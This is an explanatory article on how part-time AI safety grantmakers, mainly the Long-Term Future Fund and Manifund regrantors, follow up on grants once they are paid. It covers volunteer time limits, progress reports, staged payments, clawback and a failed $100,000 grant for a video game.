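# Grant follow-up and outcome evaluation by part-time AI safety grantmakers

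## What part-time AI safety grantmaking is

Part-time AI safety grantmakers give charitable money to AI safety projects while working mainly in another job. AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the field's early work came from individuals and very new organisations that needed a few tens of thousands of dollars, less than many large foundations are set up to give. The people who chose these small grants were often researchers and organisers in the field who spent a few hours a week on grantmaking.

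Some part-time grantmakers are fund managers, who evaluate applications and vote on grants from a fund pooled from many donors. Others are regrantors, who receive a budget from a donor or platform and make grants from it on their own judgment. In both roles, the person who picks the grant tends to know the subject well but have little time. After the grant is paid, someone still has to find out what the grantee produced, and someone has to be willing to refuse when a grantee with little to show asks for more money.

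### The Long-Term Future Fund

The main example is the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in February 2017 as one of four funds called EA Funds. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *Introducing the EA Funds* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) proposed that donors without time to compare charities would pay into a fund, and a better-informed manager would choose the recipients. All the first managers worked at GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, or at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. One of them, Nick Beckstead, ran the Long-Term Future Fund by himself. The scheme began as an experiment, and *EA Funds beta launch* (Vaughan, 2017) planned only its first three months.

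In 2018 EA Funds handed the Long-Term Future Fund to a committee chaired by Matt Fallshaw, who had cofounded the company Bellroy. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. Later committees drew more heavily on people working in AI safety. An EA Funds team page lists fund managers with their employers, which include the discussion site LessWrong, the magazine Asterisk, and METR, which tests what AI models can do.

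Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal wrote that fund managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on it and that EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. The fund grew from 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, partly because Bergal replaced three fixed application rounds a year with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. The grantees Bergal thought had turned out best included Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, and SERI MATS, a training programme for new researchers.

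Over its life the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Most were small, and many went to individuals or new projects. In 2024 one of the fund managers put the average grant at about $40,000 and the median at about $33,000. On 11 August 2026 the managers announced that they were closing the fund because they had decided to spend their time on other work. The same day, EA Funds opened a successor with full-time staff, the Transformative AI Fund.

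### Regrantors and foundation staff

Manifund is a charitable platform that has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023. At launch, it gave 14 volunteer regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each to direct. It publishes every grant with the regrantor's reasons. By mid-2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* listed 331 grants totaling $5.1 million.

At a large foundation, grantmaking is a full-time job. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement for its work on global catastrophic risks, describes four ranks of grantmaking staff. Their duties include investigating grants, keeping up relationships with grantees and, sometimes, researching how cost-effective a certain kind of past grant has been. Each grantmaker there accounts for more than $10 million in grants a year on average. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size of $40,000,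 $10 million would fund 250 grants, about as many as the whole fund made in the year to March 2023. Follow-up is anything a funder does after payment to learn what a grant produced, such as a half-hour call with the grantee. That call takes as long for a $40,000 grant as for a $4 million one, so following up on small grants takes much more time per dollar granted.

Full-time grantmakers also run short of time. Open Philanthropy reported doing lighter follow-up on individual grants than it had first planned, mostly informal calls about every six months. A Coefficient Giving staff member, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for the organization, said that some grantees who are doing well are waiting for renewal because nobody is free to investigate them. Salaried grantmakers do have the advantage that follow-up is in their job description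 and a manager can ask about it, but this doesn't guarantee that it happens.

The case for part-time grantmakers is mostly that they can find good grants. AI safety experts' own work is valuable, and Manifund argued in 2025 that regranting lets donors use their judgment without taking them away from it. It also expected regrantors to stay closer to their grantees than a fund manager or program officer responsible for hundreds of grants, which might lead to some informal follow-up. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* adds that everyone's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so the first $100,000 that a well-placed person gives away will often do more good than the last $100,000 from a professional. The same post says the model is easy to scale because a platform can raise the budgets of regrantors who make good grants, though this only works if somebody finds out which grants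 were good.

### Hits-based giving

Funders of this kind expect most of their grants to achieve little. This approach is usually called hits-based giving, and it accepts many failures because a few successes may be large enough to outweigh them all. Open Philanthropy made the case for it in a 2016 essay, using a simplified comparison of two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value, each outcome multiplied by its probability, is 500 deaths prevented in both cases, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy added that work more than 90% likely to fail can be worth funding, and compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the returns. One of its historical examples is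 Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the sole funder of the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill.

If this is right, a single failed grant is very weak evidence about the skill of the person who chose it. Suppose, for illustration, that a good grantmaker picks a hit one time in ten and a poor one picks a hit one time in twenty. The good one fails on 90% of grants and the poor one on 95%, so each failure multiplies the odds that the grantmaker is good by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. An observer who starts at 50% should put the chance that the grantmaker is good at 49% after one failure, 37% after ten in a row, and 6% after fifty in a row.

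Luck is therefore a weaker excuse for poor results over many grants. Across 820 grants, a 10% hit rate would yield about 82 hits and a 5% rate about 41, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. Counting hits is crude, since one hit may be worth more than all the others together, but even a crude count requires someone to check how the grants turned out.

The argument also covers only one sort of failure. If a researcher spends six months on a promising idea that leads nowhere, the funder knew that could happen. A hits-based funder expects most projects to have little impact, but doesn't expect most grantees to fail to do the work. Suppose that 5% of a good grantmaker's grantees never do the work, against 20% of a poor one's. An observer who thought the grantmaker equally likely to be good or poor should then, after a single such case, lower the probability that the grantmaker is good from 50%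 to 20%. Anyone judging a grantmaker by a failed grant therefore needs to know why it failed, and the absence of a published result isn't enough to establish that.

Manifund says in its 2026 post that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". In the first illustration, one hit moves the observer further than one failure does, from 50% to 67%. And if a single grant did more good than the whole programme cost, the money was well spent. But it is harder to tell whether the grantmaker's judgment was good. A poor grantmaker who made a hundred grants would still have about five hits, and a list of successes compiled afterwards would leave out the other ninety-five grants. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in a footnote to its essay that its own historical examples may suffer from this survivorship bias.

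Some of the essay's practical advice also makes follow-up harder. It recommends backing strong people with few or no conditions, and it warns staff not to avoid a grant merely because the reasons would be hard to explain in public. Both practices may well lead to better grants, but they also leave less on record to compare with the results.

### From application to publication

A grant can pass through seven steps. The table shows what a funder (or, at the last step, an outsider) could learn from each and whose time it would take.

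| Step | What someone could learn | Who has to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Application | What the applicant plans to do, and what would count as success | The applicant, and the grantmaker if the plan is vague |
| Decision | What the grantmaker expected, and with how much confidence | The fund manager who investigates and those who vote, or a regrantor alone |
| Payment | Nothing yet about results, but the terms determine what the funder can ask for later | Operations staff, with the grantmaker setting any special conditions |
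| Progress report | What the grantee did with the money, in the grantee's own words | The grantee, and someone at the fund who reads it |
| Renewal request | Whether the first grant led anywhere | The grantee, and a grantmaker who compares the old plan with the result |
| Retrospective review | How a whole set of past grants turned out | A fund manager with time to spare, or a paid evaluator |
| Publication | Whether the funder's judgment deserves trust | Someone who writes up the findings and settles with grantees what can be public |

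Part-time grantmakers use most of their expertise when deciding whether to fund an application. According to a 2023 job advertisement from the Long-Term Future Fund, a primary investigator usually studies the application, writes notes and gives a tentative score, and other fund managers then read the notes and vote. Bergal says that by 2023 only one fund manager looked at most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer. A Manifund regrantor decides alone, and the platform's staff then check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission. Later evaluators benefit from knowing the funding bar at the time, which is the expected value per dollar that a grant had to reach for approval. The bar falls when money is plentiful, so a grant that looks weak when money is scarce may have been a reasonable choice when it was made.

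The funder can still arrange to learn more when it pays the grant. It can use staged payment, releasing the money in parts as the grantee meets agreed conditions, or reserve the right to recover money already paid (clawback). Both require someone to define satisfactory progress beforehand, which is hard for speculative research.

A grant can't be paid without the first three steps, but the other four depend on someone wanting to know what the grant achieved. Grantees have a reason to request a renewal, which is a further grant to the same person or project, and the request brings the earlier work to a grantmaker's attention when it matters to a decision. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator may ask for occasional updates after payment, and a renewable grant gets a new investigation as its end approaches. But a grantee who achieved nothing and moved on to another job may never ask for more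 money, so a fund that learned only from renewals would miss many of those cases. A retrospective review, which assesses a set of grants after the work was due, could catch them.

A fund can publish information about its grants at the start or end of this process. A payout report is a fund's public list of its grants in one period, often with the reasons for making them. It usually appears before the work is finished, so it describes what the fund managers hoped the grants would achieve. To publish outcomes, a fund needs the results of the later steps and must be willing to name, or at least describe, the grants that achieved little.

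## How much time fund managers have for follow-up

The Long-Term Future Fund was short of time for follow-up even when it was small. In March 2019 it granted a total of $875,150 to 21 recipients. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund manager Oliver Habryka also posted the details on the Effective Altruism Forum and answered questions there. One reader asked whether the fund planned to follow up and what success would look like for each grant. The fund manager who replied, almost certainly Habryka, wanted to follow up but said that doing it solidly needed continuous engagement, which would be demanding for anyone then on the fund. The manager wondered about employing someone half-time to follow up with grantees, do research and help with write-ups, but for the time being expected to check past work when grantees applied again.

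A half-time employee would have made a large difference in 2020, when the fund made 34 grants. Assuming a full working year of 1,800 hours, they would have had 900 hours, or about 26 per grant. That is enough to read whatever the grantee had written, talk to them and ask an expert for an opinion. The fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, which would have left a half-time employee about 3.4 hours for each. EA Funds still had only one full-time employee by then, Caleb Parikh.

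### More applications, fewer hours for each

Applications grew much faster than the number of people reading them. The fund had five managers in mid-2020 and received 211 applications that year. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878. In an April 2023 payout report, Bergal listed nine managers, five of whom were temporary guests. The fund asked each manager for at least five hours a week, but Bergal said that in practice people worked less.

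If everyone worked five hours a week for 50 weeks of the year, which is a generous assumption, the five managers of 2020 would have had 1,250 hours in total, or 5.9 hours per application. The nine managers of 2023 would have had 2,250 hours, or 2.6 hours per application. Managers had to fit reading, calls, references, votes and email into those hours before they looked at any grant already paid. The estimate leaves out any extra time Parikh gave the fund as an employee.

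In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote mostly about how the fund had become slower and less reliable. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but a few applicants waited far longer, and the fund often couldn't promise an answer before an applicant's deadline. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. Bergal hoped individual managers would keep writing them voluntarily, but hardly any did. The managers also talked to each other less, which Bergal described as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

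Bergal saw no particular reason to think the grants themselves had got worse, but it is hard to see how anyone would have known. Bergal doesn't list follow-up on past grants among the losses, probably because the fund had never done much of it.

The lapsed payout reports are a good guide to what a fund gives up when it runs out of time. Bergal saw a choice between making more good grants and adding to the wider community's knowledge, and thought making grants mattered more for this fund. Follow-up is even easier to neglect than payout reports, because nobody is waiting for news of a grant that ended last year, whereas an applicant with a deadline will write to ask what is happening.

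Recruiting more managers provided more hours but also made more work for the chair. Bergal, as chair, spent more time on each application when its evaluator was new to the fund, and found that weaker recruits added work at the point where the process was already stuck. The chair also couldn't rely on regular hours from people who had another main job and no formal manager at the fund. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost a major source of money. The fund then received more applications, each decision was harder because money was scarce, and at least one fund manager was busy with the aftermath.

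Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, wrote in a comment that managers with so little time relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. This made people they already knew much more likely to get money. She suggested hiring fund managers with more time and less expertise. Relying on personal networks probably also affects what managers learn after making a grant. They will hear how a friend's project went without arranging a call, though perhaps in flattering terms, and may hear nothing about a stranger's.

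### The hours that follow-up would need

Suppose someone spends four hours on each of the 263 grants: an hour with the original application and the grantee's report, an hour looking at what the grantee produced, a half-hour call, and the rest on scheduling, notes and reminders to people who haven't replied. The total is 1,052 hours a year, or about 0.6 FTE. The table varies the hypothetical hours per grant and compares each total with the 2,250 hours that nine managers would have had for everything.

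| Hours per grant | What the time might cover | Total hours | FTE | Share of the managers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A search for anything the grantee published | 66 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 1 | Comparing the application with the grantee's report | 263 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 4 | Examining the work and calling the grantee | 1,052 | 0.58 | 47% |
| 10 | Also asking an outside expert and writing an assessment | 2,630 | 1.46 | 117% |

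Volunteers could fit in the quarter-hour search, which would take each manager about seven hours a year. An hour per grant would take nearly six weeks of each manager's time on the fund, which is a lot but possible. Four hours per grant would take 23 weeks, and applicants would wait much longer for answers. Ten hours per grant would take more time than the whole team had.

A smaller fund whose volunteers give less time has the same difficulty. Informal notes from around 2024 by Austin Chen and others at Manifund describe about five part-time managers, with volunteers giving about ten hours a month, and two full-time staff. Some entries are marked as guesses, but five people working ten hours a month would supply 600 hours a year. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the fund paid 141 grants in the eleven months to March 2024. Spending four hours on each would take 564 hours.

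Fund managers could limit the time needed for follow-up by evaluating only a sample of grants. One of the fund's managers told donors that many grants were too small to be worth evaluating in detail, so any deeper evaluation would have to cover a subset, perhaps the grants on which managers had disagreed. Spending ten hours on each of 26 grants, a tenth of the year's total, would take about as long as spending one hour on every grant.

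A volunteer team would have time to find out whether grantees were doing the work, but it would need to follow up on many more than 26 grants to find out whether it was good at picking hits. In the earlier illustration, 5% of a good grantmaker's grantees never do the work, against 20% of a poor one's. A random sample of 26 would include about one such case for the good grantmaker and about five for the poor one, a noticeable difference. If the good grantmaker picks hits 10% of the time and the poor one 5%, the sample would include two or three hits for the good grantmaker and about one for the poor one, and luck could easily reverse the order. The managers might learn more about their own judgment from a sample chosen for disagreement, but it wouldn't give a fair estimate of either rate.

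Follow-up goes faster if somebody wrote down beforehand what the grant should achieve, but writing that down also takes time. A fund manager who had made forecasts for LessWrong said that a useful set took at least five to ten hours. That is longer than the four-hour check itself, and for 263 grants it would come to at least 1,315 hours. At one stage the managers scored every grant from −5 to +5, which is a much quicker way to record what they expected, but a reviewer can learn little from a single number about what to look for.

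Paying someone to do the follow-up looks more feasible than finding the hours among volunteers. In October 2023, the fund advertised for a full-time chair at $120,000 to $240,000 a year. At those salaries, 0.58 FTE would cost about $70,000 to $140,000, before benefits. That is 0.8% to 1.5% of the $9.1 million the fund granted in the year to March 2023, or the equivalent of two to four average grants.

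In *Review of past grants*, a 2024 forum thread that began with a complaint about grants with little to show for them, one reader proposed spending 2% of the fund's budget on an outside evaluator. Assuming a budget of $1 million a year, the reader calculated that this would provide $60,000 to assess three years of grants, which a competent person might do in four to six months. The fund was several times larger, and at $9.1 million, 2% would be $182,000 for a single year. A fund manager in the thread was sad about the lack of published evaluations and said that better public retrospectives would be a top priority if they had more time alongside their other responsibilities.

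### Whether part-time work is the problem

The managers themselves thought part-time work was part of the problem. In its advertisement for a chair, the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that its "part-time fund manager setup reduces reliability and consistency" and that the managers never seemed to have enough time to give grantees detailed feedback regularly. By mid-2024, the fund had stopped considering new candidates, Parikh was chair, and Linchuan Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on this fund.

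When the manager in the 2024 thread wished for time to do retrospectives, the fund had more paid time than a year earlier. The managers were writing much more in public, including appeals to donors, and Zhang described what several grants had produced. But at a fund with 825 applications in eleven months, new applications can crowd out even a full-time employee's follow-up. Follow-up would be better protected if it were someone's only job.

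In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (August 2026), Parikh argued that the community's ability to notice underrated considerations and act on them was a bigger bottleneck than "evaluator hours" to spending the expected donations from AI company employees well. Many people in the field were then calling for more grantmaking capacity because they expected these donations to total billions of dollars.

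One argument for part-time grantmaking is that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and rarely understand an area deeply unless they worked in it for years beforehand. This makes it hard for them to become convinced of a promising idea that others overlook, and their past commitments make it harder to change direction quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to fund.

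One of the fund's own grants supports part of this. The fund had supported the researcher Logan Smith for two years, at $40,000 every six months. Smith's team published results on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable features inside language models. Zhang counted such work, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's work, published at around the same time, was much more valuable because only Anthropic had given other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it. Zhang was already working full-time, and another week on the question might not have helped. A part-time manager who did interpretability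 research would have had a better chance of settling it.

This argument is about judgment, though, and much of follow-up requires very little of it. Any careful person can find out whether a grantee finished the paper, ran the course or took another job after two months. The fund needs an expert to judge whether a finished paper is any good. An employee could do the checking and pass the difficult cases to part-time experts, who would then spend their few hours on questions only they can answer.

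Parikh concedes something close to this, saying that grantmaking within the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, "greatly benefits from focused, dedicated capacity", especially for working through small grants and coordinating with operations staff. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were small. Parikh is describing the work of processing grants rather than following them up, but both tasks consist largely of keeping track of many people and dates, which Bergal thought part-time managers were bad at.

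The fund closed mostly for other reasons. Parikh, who stressed that other managers might disagree, said that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017 and that several now ran large programmes. The managers had also found work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders distribute grants together. The grants that most excited Parikh often caused legal difficulty for the Centre for Effective Altruism, because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had begun to let the charity's constraints limit which grants to consider.

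According to Parikh, the managers closed the fund rather than pass on its name because its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. This is fair to donors, who can judge the new team on its own results. It also means that much of what the managers knew about old grants will be lost unless they write it down or pass it on. Parikh planned to advise the successor, which should preserve some of that knowledge.

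### Funds with paid staff

Paid staff at other funds also have limited time for evaluation. The Animal Welfare Fund, which is also part of EA Funds, had 1.3 FTE when a reader asked its managers for annual reports on what past grants had achieved. The manager who answered wanted to publish more but named two obstacles, limited capacity and the possible effect on grantees. Staff spent most of their time finding and evaluating grants, making decisions and tracking impact internally.

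At 1,800 hours per FTE, 1.3 FTE is 2,340 hours a year, about the same as the 2,250 hours estimated above for the Long-Term Future Fund's nine managers. One of those managers had said that the fund evaluated past work in detail when a grantee applied for renewal, and otherwise looked back at old grants informally. The two funds had different workloads, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that one or two people whose job description includes tracking may follow up on more of the grants that never come up for renewal than nine people with about the same total hours.

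It is harder to say whether more staff leads to better grants. In 2023, Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, compared the Long-Term Future Fund with a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which also advises wealthy philanthropists. Longview could show the evaluators documents from its follow-up on several past grants, but *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found no clear reason for a donor to prefer either fund. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the researchers had about ten working days per organisation and saw only some of Longview's grants, and because Giving What We Can had set up the fund that Longview ran.

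A closer test is the Transformative AI Fund, which took over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's scope. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time, and in August 2026 EA Funds was recruiting a full-time programme officer to join him. On the fund's donation page, *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds offers donors "a full-time team that sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes". The team had only just started, so it can't have done much tracking of its own grants yet. But the new fund advertises follow-up as a reason to donate, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had treated it as something they would like to do if they had time.

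The new team should have enough time for follow-up at first. The old fund's managers gave it about $0.9 million to start with, which would pay for about 26 grants of the average size in the year to March 2023. Four hours of follow-up on each would take 104 hours.

Two full-time fund managers would run short of time if the fund grew to its predecessor's size. If each spent 80% of an 1,800-hour year on grantmaking, they would have 2,880 hours between them. With the 878 applications and 263 grants of 2022–23, four hours of follow-up per grant would leave them 2.1 hours per application. The nine part-time managers had 2.6 hours per application, by the estimate above, with no follow-up. The two full-time managers would have to choose between spending time on applicants and on past grants, as the part-time managers did, unless EA Funds hired more staff as the fund grew, which it hopes to do.

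EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund and has promised the first before the end of 2026. That report can show how quickly the team answers applicants and what it has funded, but it can't show much about outcomes because most grants made since August will still be running. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* says the fund has not yet been evaluated and that it is too early to tell how full-time leadership will affect it. Giving What We Can considers it a good sign that the old managers handed over money they could have given out as grants themselves. It expects to evaluate the fund once there is a record of grants to review, most likely in early 2027.

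## What happens between payment and final report

Every Long-Term Future Fund grantee signed an agreement and had to send a progress report every six months. The fund had also tried office hours, had sometimes paid grants in stages, and could in some circumstances ask for money back. A member of its staff, almost certainly Parikh, described these measures in June 2024 in the comments on *Review of past grants*, after a reader asked what conditions the fund had attached to a $100,000 grant for a video game that never seemed to have appeared.

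### Agreements and progress reports

Parikh says the agreement covered the purpose of the grant, the records the grantee had to keep, monitoring, prohibited uses, liability, and when the fund could recover the money. A standard agreement takes little of a grantmaker's time. It gives the funder a right to ask for results and a stated purpose to compare them with, though the funder can't learn the results from the agreement alone.

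The *SFC Grant Terms and Conditions*, used by Survival and Flourishing .Com, a company that makes grants in the same field, also restrict how grantees may use the money. Restricting a grant to a stated purpose covers someone who spends a research grant on a holiday, but not someone who works on the right project for six months and finishes nothing. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* cover both. Grantees have targets and milestones, which they can change only with written approval, and if they haven't made meaningful progress, they must explain why and what they are doing about it. A small fund that copied these terms would need someone to agree the targets and read the explanations.

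Parikh found the Long-Term Future Fund's six-monthly reports useful when the same person applied again, and they were fairly quick to read. If each of the 263 grants made in the year to March 2023 led to two reports, and a manager spent 15 minutes on each report, reading them all would take about 132 hours, or 6% of the nine managers' available time as estimated earlier. Checking the reports' accuracy would take much longer.

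The timing of reports limits what a funder can do with them. Many of the fund's grants paid for a few months of one person's work, and if a grant lasts six months, the first report arrives when the money has run out. It can inform the next decision about that person, but it comes too late to rescue the project or stop the spending.

Some grantees don't report at all. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs its own grants programme, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collected grantees' progress reports and noted that many hadn't sent one. Many people said the request had gone to their spam folder. A missing report could mean that the project failed, that the grantee is busy, or that they never saw the request, and someone has to write again to find out which. Grantees who have signed an agreement to report have more reason to reply, but a part-time fund still needs someone to notice when they don't.

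One commenter in the 2024 thread suggested a more systematic version that would take less work. Grantees would get an automatic form showing what they had written in their application, and would report how well they had met their objectives. A person would audit a random selection of the answers to keep grantees honest. Another commenter doubted that incentives could be made good enough to make self-assessments trustworthy, and would have preferred outsiders to check, even briefly, whether each project had happened. The two ideas work well together because grantees can explain things that an outsider would never find, such as a change of plan, while an outsider can easily check whether a promised website exists.

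Current grantees could talk to the fund during office hours. Some used the calls to report progress and get feedback, but the grantee chose the subject. A conversation can reveal more than a written report because the grantmaker can ask what went wrong, and it takes perhaps half an hour. But optional calls are a weak way to find failed grants, because people who have stopped work, or are embarrassed about how little they have done, have the least reason to book one. Parikh expected the fund to introduce more intensive check-ins for some speculative projects, which would reach these people if the fund chose whom to call.

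### Staged payments

A funder who pays in stages learns whether a project is on track while there is still money to withhold. The grantee also has a strong reason to send evidence of progress, since the next payment depends on it.

The fund rarely did this because somebody had to decide in advance what the grantee must achieve. Parikh was discussing such criteria with several applicants in 2024 and said that setting them could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. Doubling the earlier estimate of 2.6 hours per application would have added 684 hours across all 263 grants, or 30% of the managers' time. The true figure is probably higher, because successful applications tend to need more work than those a manager can reject quickly.

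The benefit of paying a grant in stages depends heavily on the grant's size and risk of failure. Suppose the fund pays half at the start and half after a milestone. With an average grant of about $35,000 and a 5% chance that the grantee misses the milestone, the fund saves $875 on average. With a $100,000 grant and a 50% chance, it saves $25,000 on average, for what may be only a few more hours of work. Staging every grant would have been a poor use of volunteers' time, but staging looks worthwhile for large grants to build a particular product.

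The savings also matter less when the funding bar is low. In mid-2022, when AI safety funders had plenty of money, $25,000 saved might have gone to something only slightly better. After FTX collapsed, the same amount could have paid for a strong project that the fund would otherwise have turned down. Parikh was unsure whether staging was worth the effort even in 2024, but was keen to do more of it.

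Criteria are also much harder to write for research than for a product. A game developer can promise a playable prototype by a certain date, but a researcher who promises a paper in six months may find after two that the idea doesn't work. The fund would then want the researcher to drop the idea rather than write a weak paper to collect the second payment.

Alex's Lemonade Stand Foundation, which funds research on childhood cancer, releases each later year's grant money only after its staff and scientific advisers have approved the milestones described in an annual report (*Grant Conditions & IP Agreement*, 2024). It pays through a sponsoring institution, which may be able to keep a researcher employed if approval takes a few weeks. Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees were living on their grants. With staged payments, a volunteer manager who was slow to review a milestone could have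 left a grantee without an income, even if the grantee had done everything right.

### Clawback

The fund's agreements often allowed it to recover money for unsatisfactory progress. Parikh was nervous about using that term unless both sides had clearly agreed at the start what satisfactory progress would be. Without a definition, the fund would be setting the standard after seeing the result, and a grantee could reasonably reply that speculative work often fails. Writing the definition takes as much effort as writing criteria for staged payments, and a fund that has done so would usually do better to withhold the second half of the grant than to try to recover money the grantee has already spent on rent.

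Parikh was much more comfortable recovering money that a grantee had spent on something other than the grant's purpose. That is easier to establish, though the funder has to find out about it first. Grantees often raised problems themselves, asking to use the money differently or offering to return some when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. A fund that demanded repayment whenever a project went badly would probably have fewer of these conversations, because grantees would learn to make their reports sound better.

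### The Lone Pine Games grant

The $100,000 grant that prompted these explanations was made in July 2022 to a company called Lone Pine Games. The grant was for developing and marketing a video game about the stop-button problem, aimed at the general public and people working in science and technology. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off.

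Almost two years later, *Review of past grants*, posted under the name Nicolae, found no mention of the game online except in the fund's database. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020 and, according to Nicolae, had since abandoned development and put the source code online. Nicolae had found numerous other grants with little to show for them, many worse, but chose this one because the recipient was a company rather than an individual. The case therefore can't show how common such failures were. Several readers asked for a proper review of past grants.

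The fund manager who was the primary evaluator replied that the creator didn't seem to have done much with the money, which made the grant bad in retrospect. The manager acknowledged that the company might still publish something.

It doesn't appear to have done so. An online catalogue page, *Lone Pine Games, LLC*, listed only NewCity in February 2026. The catalogue could have missed a small free game, or one released under another name, but a game with money for marketing ought to be easy to find. Other people have made games about AI safety in the meantime. Nick's *A browser game about AI safety* presents one in which the player runs a small AI lab and races a rival. It was made for a contest held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A contest for finished games is close to an extreme form of staged payment, because the sponsor doesn't pay for a game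 that never appears and the developer carries that risk.

People in the thread disagreed about whether the company had done the work, whether a game like this could do any good, and whether the grant had been reasonable in 2022. Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others.

#### Whether the company did the work

Parikh believed that the company had honoured its commitment on hours, and would otherwise have been much more inclined to recover the money. The thread doesn't include the basis for this belief, which may have been a progress report or a conversation. In either case, the information would have come mainly from the grantee. Parikh added that grantees, including those whose projects failed, generally seemed overworked compared with people in similarly paid jobs.

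The commenter who had asked about the grant's conditions proposed that when a grantee doesn't deliver the promised product, the fund should at least check that they spent a suitable amount of time trying. If they didn't, the fund should treat the money as used for an unauthorised purpose, which would bring the case under the clawback term Parikh was willing to use. The commenter thought this would be cheap and would reassure donors that grantees had made an honest effort.

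This seems a sensible minimum, but the fund would have to agree on the hours beforehand. The commenter suggested 0.4 to 0.5 of a full-time year for this grant, but admitted that the number was partly made up. At 1,800 hours a year, that is 720 to 900 hours. The primary evaluator thought $100,000 would buy two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market salaries, or about 300 to 750 hours. A developer who worked 500 hours would have given the fund fair value by the evaluator's estimate but fallen short of the commenter's figure.

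Grantees can also easily overstate their hours. An abandoned game usually leaves code, artwork and perhaps a rough playable version. A fund manager could review these in an hour without publishing them. The agreement required grantees to keep records, so the fund could have asked to see this material whenever a product failed to appear.

Even if the company worked every hour it had promised, it is unclear how far hits-based giving excuses the result. The primary evaluator compared the grant to early-stage start-ups, most of which produce nothing. The commenter who proposed the effort check accepted that nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, but thought that grantees should rarely fail to produce the game at all. Many such failures, in the commenter's view, would point to poor vetting. The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for an ordinary small game, because how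 to build one is fairly well understood and the speculative part is whether anyone will play it and learn something.

#### Whether a game could do any good

Since the company published nothing, outsiders can't judge the quality of its work. The fund's managers instead argued about *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of the game and could find almost no lasting effect. The manager also expected most applicants to do worse, since a professor of game design had made it. The primary evaluator knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that a grant of more than $100,000 for it would very likely have been worthwhile.

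Neither manager had more than anecdotal evidence. The evaluator suggested that a survey of people in the field could answer the question, and guessed that one or two respondents would mention the game. A progress report can show that a developer released a game and how many people played it, but a funder has to ask the players to find out what they did next.

#### Whether the grant was reasonable in 2022

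The primary evaluator probably wouldn't have made the grant in 2024, partly because of the missing game and partly because money had become scarcer. Parikh also thought it would fall below the 2024 funding bar. Neither opinion shows that the grant was a mistake in July 2022, when the bar was lower. A more serious criticism came from another commenter, probably one of the fund's managers, who guessed that the grant had been below the 2022 bar as well.

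Nicolae objected that Robert Miles had already explained the stop-button problem well in two videos from 2017. Others replied that a game could reach different people, and one guessed that the videos reduced the value of further explanations by about 20%. A reduction of that size isn't enough to decide the matter, and the chance of success was probably much more important.

To break even, the grant would have needed a 10% chance of producing a success worth $1 million. *How my view on using games for EA has changed* estimates that only about one in a thousand small games with a message stands out. At those odds, a success would have had to be worth $100 million. But a paid studio with a marketing budget should do much better than the typical hobbyist, and Lone Pine Games had already built and sold a playable game.

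There were also signs that it might not finish another. The company had said on Steam, an online game shop, that it planned to complete NewCity in 2021. In September 2025 Steam still listed the game as unfinished and showed that the developers' last update was more than four years old, which means they posted it at least ten months before the grant. The company may have kept working on the game elsewhere, since Nicolae dated the end of development to 2023. But an evaluator in July 2022 could have seen that the full release was late and asked why.

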